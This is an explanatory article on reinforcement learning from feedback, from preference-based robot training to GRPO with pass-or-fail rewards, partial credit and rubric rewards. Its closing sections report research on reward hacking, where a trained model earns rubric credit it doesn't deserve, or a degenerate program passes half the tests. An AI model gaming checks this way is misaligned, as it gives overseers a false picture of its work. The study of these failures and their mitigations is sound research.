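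There were therefore at least two ways to fix the mismatch. Akrour and colleagues suggested changing the judge so that it preferred longer stays. Another way was to keep the judge and end each run when the robot reached the goal. B would then be the run that spent less time away from the goal, and the judge's preference for it would teach the learner that such time counts against a run. This would suit a task in which the robot only has to arrive, but not docking, where it has to learn to stay.

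A designer can also try to change how human judges rank. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether people can learn to judge the way the learner assumes. One method gave them the information needed to apply a particular model, which is possible only if the designer already knows the true reward. Another trained them to follow the model, and a third changed the wording of the question. Rewording brought people's answers closer to the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. For a docking robot, the designer could ask "Which run stayed at the target longer?" instead of "Which run was better?"

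## How finely people can judge

Rewording a question helps only if the judge can see the difference between the two runs. Sebag and colleagues noted that judges make mistakes when two runs are close in quality or equally bad. Confusing two close runs usually does little harm, because the learner ends up with a run almost as good as the better one, but confusing bad runs can leave the learner without information about how to improve.

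In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues link these mistakes to the beginning and end of training. Every run may look equally irrelevant to the judge at first, and by the end all the runs are good and differ only slightly. In both phases the judge gains little from answering and may become careless, which leads to worse runs. The 2013 lessons therefore require fine distinctions at the beginning and end of training, when judges find them hardest to make.

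### A model of the judge's mistakes

Suppose that the new run is better than the old one by z, measured by what the judge really wants. If the new run is worse, z is negative. The model that Akrour and colleagues used in 2013 and 2014 gives the judge a threshold δ. The judge is always right about differences larger than δ. For smaller ones, the probability of the answer "better" rises steadily with z:

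P = 1/2 + z / 2δ

With a threshold of 0.4, the judge recognises an advantage of 0.1 in 62.5% of cases and an advantage of 0.2 in 75%. If the two runs are equally good, the judge guesses.

The learner doesn't know the threshold. It could assume that the judge has a single fixed threshold and try to work it out, but then one gross mistake could prevent it from ever identifying what the judge wants. Akrour and colleagues let the threshold change from one answer to the next and treat every value between 0 and M as equally likely. This is slower if the judge is in fact steady, but it allows for judges who change their minds or take turns. For a positive z, averaging over all the thresholds gives

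P = (1/M) × [ z + ∫ (1/2 + z/2δ) dδ ] = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / z))

where the integral runs from z to M. The z in the brackets accounts for thresholds below z, at which the judge is certain to be right. The result is the formula that the docking robot used.

In this model, the chance of a mistake depends on the difference between two runs but not on how good they are. A person who has watched ten hopeless runs may stop looking closely and guess, even when one of the next two is clearly better. In their workshop paper, Akrour and colleagues mention such "disinterest" as a source of errors, but their formula has no separate term for it.

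The model also assumes that people never misjudge a difference larger than M. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however different the runs are, and so gets at least 5% of even the easiest questions wrong.

### The cost of underrating the judge

Akrour and colleagues found in 2014 that how competent the learner assumes the judge to be can affect how often the judge is wrong. They used the grid of 25 states, with a program as the judge. The program made random mistakes according to the model, with M set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1, where a higher value means a less competent judge. The learner used its own value for M, which was either correct or too high. They ran each of the six combinations 21 times, with 60 answers per run.

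A learner that sets M too high learns less from each answer. Suppose the new run is better by 0.2 according to one guess about the judge, and worse by 0.2 according to another. If the judge answers "better", a learner with M at 0.25 favours the first guess by 92 to one. A learner with M at 1 favours it by only about three to one, and needs four such answers to become as confident.

The judge's real competence had the largest effect on how fast the learner improved. The learner improved faster with the best judge, even when it badly underrated that judge, than with a middling judge it rated correctly. But the best judge made more mistakes when the learner underrated it, although the judge's settings were the same.

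Akrour and colleagues attribute this to the runs the judge had to compare. A learner that discounts the judge's answers improves slowly, so it keeps showing runs that are hard to tell apart. By their formula, the best judge is wrong 1% of the time when two runs differ by 0.2, 24% when they differ by 0.05, and 36% when they differ by 0.02. A learner that trusts a competent judge soon finds better runs, which makes the next comparisons easier.

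Sebag and colleagues claim that underrating the judge increases mistakes, however competent the judge is. But their error-rate plots compare two learners only for the best judge, so there is less evidence for the other two judges. They also didn't test a learner that overrates its judge. In their slides, they conclude that it helps to be somewhat cautious about the judge's mistakes, but not too cautious.

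### Making the first runs easier to rank

If poor early runs cause mistakes, the learner can try to start with better ones. The system Akrour and colleagues built in 2011 did this by choosing two eventful and dissimilar first runs.

It measured how eventful a run was by the entropy of the time spent in each state. A run that divides its time equally between four states scores 2 bits, while a run that stays in one state scores 0. For the second run, the learner looked for the greatest difference from the first:

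Δ = (a + b − c) / √((a + c)(b + c))

Here a is the number of states that only the first run visited, b is the number that only the second visited, and c is the number that both visited. If each run visited four states, the pair scores −1 when the runs visited the same states and 2 when they had none in common.

In the experiment with two robots exploring together, this start had little effect after the first steps, as in the maze, and may have done some harm by the end. But the judge in both experiments was a program, which can't get bored as a person can, so the results don't show whether a more eventful start would help a person.

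PEBBLE, a system that Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, spends more time on preparation. Its learner first practises without a judge, earning reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. By the time the judge sees the first clips, the learner can move in a variety of ways. More recent systems still begin this way.

Besides varied movement, the judge needs surroundings that reveal differences between behaviours. On an empty floor, a robot that avoids obstacles and one that ignores them may behave identically. *CRED* (2026) therefore searches for informative surroundings as well as informative runs. It tries different environment settings, looks in each for the pair of runs from which the learner would learn most by comparison, and uses the results to choose the next setting.

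### Shorter clips

Long runs can also make comparisons harder, because the judge has to remember and weigh everything that happened. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed showing the judge two short runs that start from the same state. The judge then has less to watch, and neither run has a better starting position.

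According to Akrour and colleagues, this method needed about 15 answers to balance the pole for more than 1,400 steps in the cart-pole task, and about 20 to balance the bicycle. Their own learner, which showed whole runs, needed two answers for the pole and 15 for the bicycle. They attribute its advantage on the bicycle to a more compact description of behaviour, not to the length of the runs. The comparison also gives little evidence about people, who tire of watching a run of thousands of steps.

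Short clips work only if someone knows which starting states are worth showing and the judge can evaluate part of a run on its own. A clip of the mountain car rolling backwards looks like a failure unless the judge knows that the car is gathering speed. Christiano and colleagues used human judges to train a learner on the video game Q*bert. It failed to get past the first level, and they suspected that the short clips were confusing.

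Akrour and colleagues suggested another way to make long runs easier to judge. The robot could ask which part of its behaviour the judge disliked, since a bad verdict often concerns only one or two parts of a run.

### Training several learners at once

Comparisons become harder as training progresses, because a learner that follows its current estimate of what the judge wants produces increasingly similar runs. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) addresses this by training three learners at once and asking the judge to compare one learner's runs with another's.

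All three learners share one estimate of what the judge wants. One of them, the reference, is rewarded only for doing well by this estimate. The other two also get a bonus for behaving in recognisably different ways, as measured by a neural network that predicts which learner produced a run. They receive the bonus only while they score at least about 90% as well as the reference. After each round of answers, both copy the reference's policy, and the bonus pauses so that they can adjust to the new estimate.

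Driss and colleagues tested this with a program that answers at random when two clips are too similar. If the clips have true scores R₁ and R₂, it guesses whenever

|R₁ − R₂| < ε × max(R₁, R₂)

When ε was 0, meaning the program made no mistakes, PB² did about as well as QPA, a single-learner method that collects judgements on its most recent runs. When ε was 0.1, PB² scored about 750 at making a simulated figure walk, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. PB²'s advantage was clearest in two of the four movement tasks.

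They also tested how much the methods could learn from very few answers. The next table gives average scores (higher is better) over five training runs on two navigation tasks. RUNE is a method that explores where several estimates of the judge's wishes disagree.

| Task and number of answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space, 2 | −504 | −521 | −472 | −450 |
| Open space, 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
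| Open space, 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
| Maze, 4 | 64 | 36 | 62 | 72 |
| Maze, 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Maze, 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

The first row for each task shows the scores after a few randomly chosen comparisons and practice without a judge, before the differences between the methods matter. PB² then quickly took the lead in the open space, but in the maze it was the worst of the four methods after eight answers and the best after 20. The scores also varied widely between training runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

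The 2026 journal version by Driss and colleagues again concludes that variety makes learning considerably more robust to a judge's mistakes. However, the program's threshold for telling clips apart rises with their value. With ε at 0.1, it picks at random between clips worth 500 and 540 but reliably tells 10 from 12. It is therefore very good at telling bad clips from very bad ones, unlike the judges Sebag and colleagues describe. The experiments support using variety to handle close comparisons between good runs, but they don't show that it helps a person who sees all failures as equally hopeless.

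### Comparisons, scores and ratings

A score for each run carries more information than a comparison, but a learner can't always use it. Christiano and colleagues tested this with answers from a program, so human error played no part. One learner received comparisons between clips, while another received each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better for controlling simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the robots' rewards varied so much in size that they were hard for the learner to predict. On Atari video games, the two formats gave different results, but neither was consistently better.

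A further problem with scores is that people use rating scales differently. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) analyses a judge whose ratings are distorted but still put behaviours in the right order. It works out how many ratings and how many comparisons a learner needs to identify the better of two actions.

Suppose two runs are worth 0.5 and 0.7, but a lenient judge gives them average ratings of 0.80 and 0.82. The gap between the ratings is a tenth of the true gap. If individual ratings vary as much as they would with accurate averages, the learner needs about 100 times as many to tell which run is better. The same judge might see the difference at once when watching the two runs side by side.

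*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by fitting the boundaries between ratings to how often the judge uses each one. The learner estimates the utility of every clip, rescales the estimates to run from 0 to 1, and sets the boundaries so that each rating covers as many clips as the judge gave that rating. If the judge called 60 out of 100 clips "bad", the 60 lowest estimates fall within "bad". The learner can therefore learn the same thing from a strict judge as from a lenient one.

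If a clip's estimated utility is R, the learner takes the probability of a rating with boundaries L and H to be proportional to

exp(−k × (R − L) × (R − H))

where a higher k means a more consistent judge. With five equally wide ratings and k at 30, a clip estimated at 0.5 has a 62% chance of the middle rating and a 19% chance of each neighbouring one. The learner adjusts its estimates until they fit the ratings it received. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps this basic design.

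White and colleagues compared rating scales with two to eight levels. One of the researchers acted as the judge and trained a simulated running animal, the Cheetah, three times with each scale. Scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight. The researchers suggest that people can attach a clear meaning to "bad" or "very good", but find it harder to use many levels consistently. With one expert judge and three training runs per scale, the experiment is weak evidence for any particular number of levels.

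A longer scale can do worse even when the judge is a program, so human inconsistency isn't the only reason. With a simulated walker, more rating levels improved performance, and five or six levels beat comparisons. With a simulated four-legged robot, two or three levels beat comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect that the program's evenly spaced boundaries between levels didn't suit that task.

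In one study, 20 people who were new to the tasks spent 30 minutes rating clips "good" or "bad" and 30 minutes comparing clips. The clips were one or two seconds long. Participants gave about 14 ratings per minute, but only 8.7 comparisons. On the two tasks with a measurable score, ratings led to similar or better performance. Participants also found rating less demanding and less discouraging than comparing, although they liked both formats equally.

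The labels may have worked well because performance on these tasks can improve gradually. The Cheetah can run fairly well before it runs as fast as possible, so a judge can label some clips "good" long before the learner reaches its goal. White and colleagues acknowledge that ratings and comparisons both work less well when there are no good examples.

### Saying how much better

A judge can also say how strong a preference is. When Meta trained Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, people chose between two responses and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The last option also covered cases where they were unsure.

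Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used these answers to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each response a score. The usual training method penalises the reward model by

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the better and the worse response, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m from the difference in scores, with a larger margin for a stronger preference. If the scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The reward model therefore has to separate two responses further when people consider the difference large.

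The margins improved the reward model's agreement with people's choices by only about half a percentage point on average. The model agreed with people on roughly 80% of the pairs in which one response was significantly better, but on only about 55% of those in which the difference was negligible. Some of that gap may come from the model's limitations, but it fits the idea that people are partly guessing when they choose between responses of similar quality.

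Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue more generally for recording the strength of preferences. They prove that finer answers can help a reward model learn from limited data, provided that the answers are right on average. In their experiments, reward models also learned better from graded answers than from simple choices, and including some ties helped. But a scoring model supplied those grades, so the experiments don't show how reliably people can give them.

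### When plain labels are enough

Plain labels show whether a behaviour is acceptable, which comparisons cannot do. White and colleagues point out that someone limited to comparisons can't say "A is better than B, but they're both bad". A learner given only comparisons may therefore keep improving with no indication of whether it has reached an acceptable standard, or settle on the best of several poor behaviours. For the docking robot, a comparison can show which run came closest, but not whether the robot docked.

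Labels are also quicker to give. We can use the speeds from the study by White and colleagues to estimate when this makes up for the labels' lower resolution. Suppose the judge never mislabels a clip, and either answer to a comparison is equally likely. If the judge gets a share e of the comparisons wrong, each comparison carries 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the entropy formula from earlier. If a share q of the clips is good, each label carries H(q) bits.

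| Comparisons the judge gets wrong | Bits per minute from comparisons | Share of good clips at which labels carry as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 15% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 6% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.6% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.17% |

If a judge makes no mistakes with either format, labels provide more information per minute when between about 15% and 85% of the clips are good. If the judge gets a fifth of the comparisons wrong, labels provide more once one clip in 40 is good. The last row is probably too favourable to labels, because a judge who is wrong about 40% of comparisons is unlikely to label every clip correctly.

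When successes are very rare, even error-prone comparisons provide more information than good-or-bad labels. In the invented docking robot example, where one policy in 15,625 was right, a judge giving 14 good-or-bad labels per minute would provide only about 0.014 bits per minute at first. Comparing failures would provide about 18 times as much, even if the judge got 40% of the comparisons wrong. Comparisons would lose this advantage if the judge saw no difference between failures.

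Good-or-bad labels can work well for training language models when good answers are common. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a label for each response, "desirable" or "undesirable". The method matched or outperformed DPO on models with one billion to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In some tests, it matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

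Many of the labels came from splitting existing pairs, with the preferred response labelled desirable and the other undesirable. The comparison therefore tested how well a model learns from labels, not how accurately people would label responses one at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend their method when the data consists of labels or people's preferences are noisy or inconsistent, and say that DPO may be better when preferences are consistent.

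A designer can also use both formats. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, which quickly give the learner a general idea of what is good, and refining that with comparisons later. This makes sense if some early clips are already good. If they are all bad, the judge should start by comparing failures and add labels once the learner begins to succeed. The choice also depends on who or what provides the labels, since a program that checks attempts automatically can provide far more of them than a person can.

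## Language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards

When developers train language models on maths and programming, the judge is now often a program. It compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The learner is the language model, and a behaviour is one complete answer to a *prompt*, the problem or instruction the model receives. The policy is the set of probabilities the model uses to pick each *token*, a word or part of a word.

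A program can mark millions of answers consistently. But a pass-or-fail program gives every wrong answer the same mark, and on a hard problem almost every answer is wrong.

### Scoring answers against each other

Many systems learn from these marks through *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) sets out the calculation, which has four steps for each prompt:

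1. The model writes a group of G answers.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward R.
3. The learner subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It divides each difference by the spread (the standard deviation) of the group's rewards.

The result is the answer's *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (spread of R + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The learner then adjusts its parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

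Suppose 4 of 16 answers pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each fail has one of −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage is 3.87, and the 15 fails have −0.26 each. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the learner, but the update is unreliable because it depends on one or two answers that happened to pass.

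GRPO in effect turns good-or-bad labels into comparisons within the group, in which two fails always tie, and so do two passes.

### When all the answers get the same mark

If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so all the advantages are zero and the learner learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if all 16 pass, because every reward then equals the average of 1.

If each answer passes independently with probability p, all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶ and all 16 pass with probability p¹⁶.

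| Success rate | Groups with no success | Groups with no failure | Groups the learner can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | almost none | 1.6% |
| 1% | 85% | almost none | 15% |
| 10% | 19% | almost none | 81% |
| 50% | 0.0015% | 0.0015% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | almost none | 85% | 15% |

The top and bottom of the table match the two lessons that Akrour and colleagues drew from their robots. Pass-or-fail rewards don't distinguish bad answers from very bad ones when every answer fails, or good answers from very good ones when every answer passes. Failing every time is usually the more serious problem, because a model that always passes has already learned to do what the program checks. Such a model needs finer judgements only if some correct answers are better than others, for example because they are clearer.

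When all 16 answers fail, GRPO leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the model may write the same answers again. A person guessing the code of a bicycle lock learns more from each failure, because they can at least cross off that code.

Groups with identical marks also become more common as training goes on. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) explains that the model starts to pass easy prompts every time while still failing hard ones every time. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that fewer prompts then contribute to each update, which makes the updates noisier.

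*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model and every answer failed. The guide recommends using easier tasks and checking before training that some groups of answers contain both passes and fails.

Such a check needs many answers, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still fail it 64 times in a row more often than not. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) collected 595 maths problems that a model had failed in all of 64 attempts, and trained the model on them. After training with plain GRPO, the model solved 1% of them on a single attempt and 7% within 16 attempts. It could therefore probably have solved at least a few of the problems before training, given enough attempts.

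### How much a pass-or-fail answer can teach

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that methods like GRPO learn at most about one bit from each answer. The update combines the answer's advantage with the direction in which the parameters must change to make that answer more likely. The learner can compute the direction from its own parameters and the answer it wrote, so the judge contributes only the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, the learner receives at most log₂ B bits from the judge, however long the answer is.

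In one Thinking Machines experiment, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per answer, that makes about 320,000 bits, so Thinking Machines expected that the model would not need to change many parameters to learn. They trained only an add-on of about three million parameters, and the model learned as well as one in which every parameter could change. This result fits the estimate but doesn't directly measure how much information the rewards provided.

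A pass-or-fail mark carries a full bit only if passes and fails are equally common. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates 1 bit per answer when four answers in eight pass, 0.81 bits when two pass and 0.54 bits when one passes. At a success rate of 1%, the 320,000 answers would carry about 26,000 bits. Thinking Machines notes that if the model never earns a reward, the advantage contains no information and the model learns nothing.

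They add that the limit may apply only to this family of methods. A learner that also predicts what will happen in its surroundings could learn more from each attempt, as the robots in earlier examples learned from their own logs.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why such training works even though an answer can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long and receives only a single mark at the end. Pretraining probably explains much of this, because it gives the model a good prior. If a model already solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, picking out its successful answers takes only three bits of information, compared with 20 bits for finding the hidden code of 20 binary digits.

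Without a useful prior, learning takes many more attempts. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, an undated blog post, describes 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise one number out of N. It reports that the number of attempts grew in proportion to N when the only feedback was "right" or "wrong", as theory predicts for a search with one correct answer, but not when the model was given the number.

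### Skipping prompts that teach nothing

*DAPO* (2025) uses *dynamic sampling* to keep uninformative groups out of the update. It draws extra prompts and drops those whose answers all passed or all failed, until the batch is full. In its experiment, the model reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling.

This only directs training towards problems that the model already solves some of the time. It does not change the model's starting point or how fine the judgements are.

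The extra answers also take computing time. Suppose a learner keeps answering one prompt until it has at least one pass and one fail. If the first answer fails, it needs another 1/p answers on average to get a pass, and if the first answer passes, it needs another 1/(1 − p) to get a fail. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) combines the two cases into an average of

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

answers. This comes to 3 answers at a success rate of 50%, 10 at 10%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. At a success rate of zero, the learner would never finish. The paper warns that published results usually count only the steps in which the model learns, while the number of sampling steps may be five times as high.

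*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that on hard prompts dynamic sampling mainly teaches the model to avoid the wrong answers it has seen, and does less to strengthen the rare right ones. With groups of 16 and a success rate of 1%, a right answer almost always shares its group with a wrong one, so dropping the groups that are all right or all wrong hardly changes its average advantage. A wrong answer shares its group with a right one only 14% of the time, so dropping the other groups makes its average advantage about seven times as negative. The advantages within each remaining group stay the same and still add up to zero, so the imbalance appears only in the averages.

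Results from training are mixed too. In an experiment with groups of eight, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling hindered the model after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The paper suggests that the method may remove all the correct answers and leave the learner with only poor ones. This explanation doesn't match DAPO's description, in which the method drops whole groups, so the cause remains unclear.

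A less drastic method is to vary the number of attempts per prompt. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) gives more attempts to prompts with a high p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This value is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. The method also accounts for uncertainty in its estimate of p, so a prompt can still get more attempts after a few failures.

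### Training on easier problems as well

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what helps a model that never succeeds. They gave the model a list of the connections in a network where ten branches, each ten points long, spread out from a centre. The model had to write out the route from the centre to the end of a given branch. A model that could follow a branch but picked one at random would succeed one time in ten. The small 1.5-billion-parameter model they tested never succeeded, so it probably had trouble following a branch at all.

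Plain GRPO-style training failed, and so did three methods meant to cope with rare rewards:

- One method scored each step of an answer. It had the model finish the answer several times from before the step and several times from after it, and compared how often the results passed. Since every attempt failed, each step scored zero.
- A related method had a different model finish the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helper models, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the networks. About half of the steps or more then received a score other than zero, but the learner still failed and often ended up repeating the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh believe that the helpers worked too differently from the learner.
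- The last method rewarded the model for getting at least one answer right in several attempts, which should encourage variety. It made training unstable, and the model never found a right answer to build on.

Step scores based on the model's own attempts come from the same pass-or-fail check as the final mark, although they look more detailed. They can show which part of an answer helped once some attempts succeed, but if every attempt fails, they don't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

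Adding easier networks to the training data did work. When half of the networks had five branches of five points each, the model learned to solve these and then the hard ones, with the same pass-or-fail reward. By the time it succeeded on a hard network, it had already learned on the easier ones to follow a branch and go back if it was the wrong one.

Some easy problems didn't help. With networks of only two branches, the model often learned to check two branches and then answer, which is little use when there are ten. With branches of only two points, it could look up the answer in the list of connections. In both cases, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model had learned to solve only the easy half of the data. A mixture of all the difficulty levels worked, so the designers didn't have to know in advance which level would help.

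The study used one small model and one kind of puzzle, so the failed methods might do better with other models or tasks. But the explanation for the zero step scores applies to any task on which every attempt fails.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also found that the choice of easier problems matters. The learners solved puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game, by writing programs that accept or reject robots according to the coloured tape they carry. The target puzzles required programs that recognise a certain sequence of colours. After some basic puzzles, one learner practised on puzzles about colour patterns and another on puzzles that treat the tape as a number. Both kinds were about equally difficult, but only the learner that had practised on patterns mastered the target puzzles.

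### Starting partway through a solution

When suitable easier problems aren't available, a learner can start partway through a hard one. *POPE* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a known solution and asks it to continue from there. The model earns the reward if it finishes correctly, and it never trains on the text of the known solution.

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. If it starts from the beginning, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, and a group of 16 answers has about a 1% chance of containing a success. If it starts after step 14, it succeeds in 12% of attempts, and a group of 16 has an 87% chance of containing a success. The judgements are still only pass or fail, but successes are now common enough for the model to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same idea with a robot arm, starting some attempts with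 the box already in its grip.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts how much of the beginning of a known solution the model is given. The model gets a longer beginning when it fails too often and a shorter one when it succeeds too often. With the same amount of computing, this did better than a beginning of fixed length, and the smallest models gained most. The method requires a known solution and a reliable way to check answers, and it doesn't help a model that can't follow the solution. The paper tested it only on maths.

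Off-Context GRPO instead places hints in the prompt. Like the beginning of a solution, a hint changes where the model starts but not how its answer is judged. In both cases, the model must eventually learn to solve the problem without help.

### Partial credit

In programming tasks, counting the tests passed is a simple way to tell bad programs from very bad ones, since a program that passes six of ten tests is usually closer to working than one that passes none. If the reward is the share of tests passed rather than a single pass or fail, a group of failed programs can have different rewards, which give the learner nonzero advantages to learn from.

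Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on their colour-sequence puzzles. Their four-billion-parameter model had solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.02%.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | No progress |
| Share of tests passed only | Levels off after about 100 steps, with hardly any program passing every test |
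| Share of tests passed, then pass or fail | Under 1% for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit alone therefore didn't teach the model to solve the puzzles, but it made success likely enough for the model to then learn from the pass-or-fail reward. Even a very low success rate can be enough for that. Each training step covered 48 prompts, with a group of 16 answers to each. If one answer in 1,000 passed, about three groups in every four steps would contain both passing and failing answers, and training on each of those groups would make the passing answer more likely.

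This recipe uses finer judgements only temporarily, to give the learner a better starting point. The judge can then go back to pass or fail.

Sun and colleagues present the result as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. The evidence is strong for this kind of puzzle, because the model went from no successes to almost complete mastery. But the training method failed on a harder family of puzzles from the same game, where the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test.

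They also tried to shorten the long wait before the sudden rise. Reusing earlier successful answers made the rise come sooner, but the model then improved more slowly. Telling the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the rise come sooner, but training became less stable.

Partial credit may be unnecessary when a model can already solve a few of the problems. The same model started with some successes on a different set of tasks, which involved simulating bouncing balls. With pass-or-fail rewards alone, its success rate in training jumped to about 70% near step 200.

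### Marking answers against a rubric

For many questions, such as a request for medical advice, there are no tests to run and no single right answer to compare with. A *rubric* breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, each with a weight. Another language model usually acts as the judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

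R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

where s is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for urging the patient to see a doctor, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for listing warning signs. An answer that does only the last two scores 0.5, and one that lists only the warning signs scores 0.2. A judge who insisted on all three would fail both.

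*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a pass-or-fail reward is a rubric with one criterion. Adding criteria allows finer distinctions, among poor answers as well as good ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

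### Credit without a solution

The main objection to graded rewards is that a model can earn partial credit without solving the task, and may learn to do only that. In the colour-sequence puzzles, a program that accepts every robot is useless, but it passes half the tests if half of the test robots should be accepted. It then scores higher than a serious attempt that passes four tests out of ten.

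GRPO can make this worse, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. If four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages are practically the same as if they had scored 0, 0, 0 and 1. A meaningless difference of 0.01 therefore affects the learner as much as the difference between failure and success.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model earns credit it doesn't deserve. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong language model as the judge. A panel of three more capable models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many of these credits all three panel models rejected.

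| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stays between 15% and 21% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On a separate set of medical questions, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

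The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited points the answer only implied, or accepted answers that were on topic but didn't make the required point.

Training with the strong judge still made answers worse in some respects. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after this training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but accuracy fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

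The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The judge on the 2013 grid may have caused a similar problem, since it also made fine distinctions but ranked runs by the wrong feature.

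Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and didn't change the rubrics to test the cause. They trained only one model for each combination of judge and subject, and the panel may share some of the training judges' weaknesses. Even so, the gap between the verdicts with and without the rubrics is large and is in the same direction in all four main training runs.

### Making graded rewards harder to exploit

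One way to answer the objection is to finish training with a pass-or-fail check. When Sun and colleagues switched to one, partial solutions, such as a program that passed half the tests, no longer received any reward. But this works only if a complete check exists and the model already passes it occasionally. Open-ended questions usually have no such check, which is why researchers use rubrics for them.

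Stricter marking is another option. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions, and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones. They also suggest, but didn't test, adding criteria that penalise specific faults, giving existing criteria different weights, or updating the rubrics during training.

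Other papers try to repair or vary the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faults in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't keep adapting to the same list. The paper compares the training judge's marks with those of a stronger model to see whether this reduces exploitation. It also checks the reward on the full rubric, because a method that only slowed training would reduce exploitation too.

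A designer can also stop training before exploitation does much damage, but the training reward may not show when to stop. With the weak judge, it kept rising until the end of training, or nearly until then, even after the panel's score had begun to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank while the model was really improving, and stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked.

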